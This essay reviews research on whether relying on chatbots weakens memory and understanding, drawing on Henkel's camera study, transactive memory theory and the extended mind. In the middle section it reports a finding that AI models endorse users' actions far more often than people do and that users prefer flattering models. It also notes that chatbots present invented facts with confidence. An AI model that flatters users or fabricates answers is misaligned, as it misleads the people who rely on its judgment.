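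Whether a chatbot's working stays hidden depends partly on how people use it, since they can ask it to show the steps. The software developers who asked for explanations did about as well on their quiz as those who had no AI. Krakauer likewise classifies language models in two ways, depending on whether users reconstruct and check the answers or just accept them.

Generalising from Henkel's camera study to generative AI would miss a benefit, because an AI tutor, unlike a camera, can explain a subject and ask questions about it. Riva and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which 194 physics undergraduates learned more, in less time, from an AI tutor than from a class. Both used active learning, in which students work on problems instead of only listening. Each student experienced both methods, so the result is unlikely to be due to stronger students getting the tutor.

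However, that tutor was built to teach, and people often have a different experience with ordinary chatbots. For *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI for work. One said that it gave him an answer but no follow-up question or different opinion to discuss. Chatbots may also agree too readily. In research that Riva and colleagues cite, AI models endorsed what users had done about 50 per cent more often than people did, and participants preferred the models that flattered them. But in an experiment with 1,500 people, even a flattering model made decisions more accurate when there was an objectively right answer. None of this shows how well people would judge for themselves later.

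Another argument for optimism comes from the psychologist Lauren Richmond, who told Frankel that offloading can leave people more capacity for complex tasks such as solving problems. The experiments on saving word lists support this on a small scale. With AI, though, people have to spend some of the saved effort on checking. Several workers whom Meske and colleagues interviewed described correcting or verifying the AI's output, which nobody has to do with a photograph. How much people gain then depends on how much time is left and whether they use it to learn something.

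### Do people need knowledge to judge the answers?

*The Memory Paradox* (Oakley, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) argues that people need knowledge in their own memory to evaluate and guide what an AI produces. It distinguishes knowing something from knowing where to find it. For example, a student may remember that an AI can explain photosynthesis but not how plants turn sunlight into energy.

Their argument rests on schemata, the mental frameworks into which people organise what they know. Schemata create expectations that help people notice when something is wrong. Suppose a chatbot states that a tree gets most of its solid material from the soil. A student who knows that plants build sugars from carbon dioxide and water has a reason to doubt this, but one who knows only that the chatbot can explain photosynthesis does not, and so will probably not look for another source.

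Adhikari (2026), in *Doom Researching*, compares the user to a manager with a junior colleague. A manager who doesn't understand the work can approve it but can't judge it, and may still feel in charge. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) adds that people who catch a model's errors in their own field may still trust it in fields where they can't check. Both papers are mainly theoretical, so they explain how such misplaced trust could arise but don't establish how common it is.

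The value of a user's knowledge also depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. A knowledgeable user who catches 80 per cent of the errors is left with 10, while a less knowledgeable user who catches 20 per cent is left with 40. If a better model makes only 10 errors, they are left with 2 and 8, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 errors to 6. This assumes that both users still catch the same share, although a better model's errors may be harder to spot. As models improve, the argument for having this knowledge becomes weaker for everyday questions but remains strong where a single mistake could be disastrous.

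People can sometimes check an answer without much expertise, for example by running code. The argument also doesn't establish how much people should memorise. A basic understanding of how plants grow is enough to catch the error about soil, and memorising a list of tree species wouldn't help.

Oakley and colleagues also make a much larger claim, about general ability. Average IQ scores rose for decades, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect, but the rise has since stopped or reversed in several high-income countries. Oakley and colleagues think reliance on external memory aids contributed to this, along with digital distraction and a move away from memorisation in schools. The timing alone is weak support for their explanation. A national average can't show whether the people who relied most on devices declined most. Even if all three changes together caused the fall, we still wouldn't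 know how much of it was due to the tools.

### Were earlier alarms wrong?

People who think the fears about AI are exaggerated often point to writing and calculators. Margondai and colleagues observe that few people believe literacy has made humans worse at thinking, despite the warning in Plato's *Phaedrus*. Pupils who used calculators mostly kept or improved their arithmetic.

Frankel also thinks Socrates' fears look misplaced, and cites evidence that writing things down improves memory. But that evidence is about the act of writing, and Socrates was worried about people who rely on what is already written. He may have been partly right. People who own books probably do memorise fewer long passages than people who have none, though most of us would accept that loss in exchange for the books.

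The history of writing shows that people can forget a great deal of stored information and still think well, although it doesn't show that tools have no drawbacks for their users. This is a good reason not to expect general mental decline from every new tool, and the data on older adults who use digital technology support the same conclusion.

The calculator studies are only partly reassuring, because their pupils kept practising written arithmetic. The equivalent for AI would be a school where pupils use chatbots but still regularly write and solve problems themselves.

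### The person or the person with the tool?

Most of the research described so far tests people without their tools, and some philosophers would question whether that is the right test. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with a memory impairment who writes important information in a notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and so can count as part of his mind. On this view, testing Otto without his notebook is a bit like testing someone else without part of their memory, and the same would apply to testing Henkel's students without their photos.

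In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) restate the idea that things outside the body can sometimes be part of a person's mental states and processes. According to Adhikari, Clark argued in another 2025 article that AI systems could in principle play this role. He also called for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits of critical checking that keep delegation from damaging people's own thinking. Clark told Frankel that people should treat AI like a colleague who "sometimes has great ideas, but sometimes is entirely off the rails".

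That advice fits awkwardly with the original theory. In *Cognition and the Web*, Heersmink and Sutton list four conditions that Clark and Chalmers proposed for an outside resource to count as part of the mind. It must be reliably present and easy to access, and the person must trust it and have endorsed its contents in the past. Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, as Margondai and colleagues point out, but people should fact-check a chatbot. By these conditions, a chatbot therefore comes closer to being part of a user's mind when the user doesn't check its answers.

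Heersmink and Sutton avoid this problem by treating such conditions as matters of degree. They ask how closely a tool is integrated into a person's thinking, for instance how often the person uses it and whether information flows both ways. This seems more useful than a strict boundary. A closely integrated tool could still leave someone less able to think without it.

The main objection to assessing only the person with the tool is that tools fail, change and disappear. Clark shares this concern, and told Frankel that power cuts and cyberattacks could leave people vulnerable. A defender of the extended mind might reply that brains fail too, and that losing the notebook would be a real injury to Otto. But if losing a tool is an injury, relying on one gives people another way to be injured. Chatbot users also lack the control Otto has over his notebook, because the company that runs the chatbot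 can alter or withdraw it.

Whether to assess a person with or without their tools depends on what we want to know. If an accountant will always have her software, her results with it are the best guide to the quality of the accounts. But to find out whether she would notice a fault in the software, we have to test what she understands herself. Riva and colleagues recommend measuring the two separately.

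Adding a person to an AI doesn't always improve the result. Riva and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Most of those experiments used older and simpler AI systems, and their results varied widely. As AI gets better at a task, though, a person can improve on it only by recognising when it is wrong, so what people know without it still matters.

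### Can a chatbot be a transactive memory partner?

Under Wegner's theory, a chatbot would be a partner, as Ana is for Ben. Ben has to know which things Ana knows, she has to keep the information, and he has to be able to get it from her when he needs it.

Heersmink and Sutton concluded that the Web doesn't fully meet these requirements. People learn what is online, but they seldom store anything there themselves because most of it was there already. The Web also doesn't depend on them in return. Heersmink and Sutton contrast this with a couple trying to recall a show they saw on their honeymoon over 40 years earlier. The wife couldn't remember the title but recalled that John Hanson was in it, and the husband needed that cue to name it as *Desert Song*.

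Wilson, Goodge and colleagues (2026), in *What Role(s) Will GenAI Play in Human Memory?*, argue on theoretical grounds that generative AI comes closer to being a real partner. People can talk with it, tell it what to remember and receive reminders from it. But Rubin (2025), in *Teamwork makes the dream work*, writes that it isn't evident whether teams of people and AI could develop transactive memory.

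Ben's directory is useful because it has limits, so he asks Ana about the plumber but perhaps not about tax. A chatbot's limits are hard to learn because it produces a fluent answer on almost any subject. One worker interviewed by Meske and colleagues complained that "it always acts as if it knows everything, even when it doesn't".

The interviewees generally trusted AI to improve the wording of text whose content they already knew, but not to supply unfamiliar facts. Meske and colleagues suggest adding "trust markers" to the theory, so that a person's directory includes which answers to check as well as whom to ask. This is a sensible addition, though users would have to update their markers whenever the model changed. The evidence is also limited to self-reports from 14 regular users, who may check answers less often than they think.

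How stable a chatbot's storage is depends on where the information is kept. A chatbot's answers can draw on what the model learned in training, on the current conversation and sometimes on a separate store of notes or documents. Users don't control what the model learned in training, and it can change when the company replaces the model. Danisan interviewed 12 users of ChatGPT and Character.AI for a student thesis about chatbots that lose track of personal information people have shared with them. Several said that the information from a conversation disappeared when they began a new one. Saved memory can solve that problem, though perhaps not completely, so their experience may reflect the products or settings they used.

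Smart and colleagues built a system that stores information separately from the language model that uses it. They split 58 of Clark's publications into passages and converted each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and gives them to the model along with the question. Because the passages are outside the model, Smart and colleagues could switch to newer models without changing the store, although a new model might interpret the same passage differently.

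Retrieval is the least dependable part. If Ben asks Ana for a phone number she doesn't have, she will usually say so, but a chatbot may produce a plausible number that nobody gave it. Even when the stored information is accurate, the software may pick the wrong passage, and the experiments with secretly altered lists suggest that a user who has forgotten the original can't easily tell. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, argues that false beliefs and distorted memories can develop in this way when a person talks with an AI. The argument is philosophical and doesn't measure how often this happens.

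A chatbot also doesn't need its user to remember anything. In a couple, each partner is responsible for some area and becomes the expert in it. Wilson and colleagues warn that AI users may have no such responsibility. Wegner expected people to use the effort they saved to learn their own areas in more depth, but a person whose chatbot covers every subject has no area of their own unless they choose one.

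Researchers have begun to measure these partnerships with questionnaires. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes one developed by Akgun and Toker that asks how far users see the AI as specialised, credible and easy to coordinate with. Users' answers can show that they regard a chatbot as a partner, but not that it reliably stores the information they give it.

A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether a person and a chatbot work as a transactive memory system. People would give a chatbot 20 facts over several conversations and read another 20 without saving them. A week later, researchers would test their memory for all 40 and ask which ones they had saved. They would also ask the chatbot for the saved facts and for ten that nobody had given it. The pair would qualify if people remembered fewer of the saved facts but knew which ones they were, and the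 chatbot returned those facts without inventing the other ten. For now, a chatbot seems able to serve some of the functions of a memory partner if it has a store that its user can inspect; otherwise, it is more like a reference book that sometimes contains invented entries.

### What can we infer from Henkel's study?

Having a record of something, or a finished piece of work, doesn't show that a person remembers or understands it, so researchers have to test the person without it. This is true of AI as well as cameras, as the experiment with the Turkish pupils confirmed. Henkel's zoom result is also a good reason to study how people use a tool and not only whether they use it, though it doesn't show which ways of using AI are best.

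Other comparisons are only analogies. Someone who has a chatbot summarise a report is a little like someone who photographs a painting and walks on. We might expect both to remember less, and the ChatGPT users who couldn't quote their own essays fit this. But the photographer saw the painting, while the other person may never have read the report, so they could forget for quite different reasons and to different degrees.

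Henkel did not test whether AI makes people lose skills, reason less well or become increasingly dependent on it, so those claims need separate evidence. Reassuring claims need it too. Even if the camera effect were only a brief lapse of attention, that would not show that a student can safely have a chatbot do all her homework.
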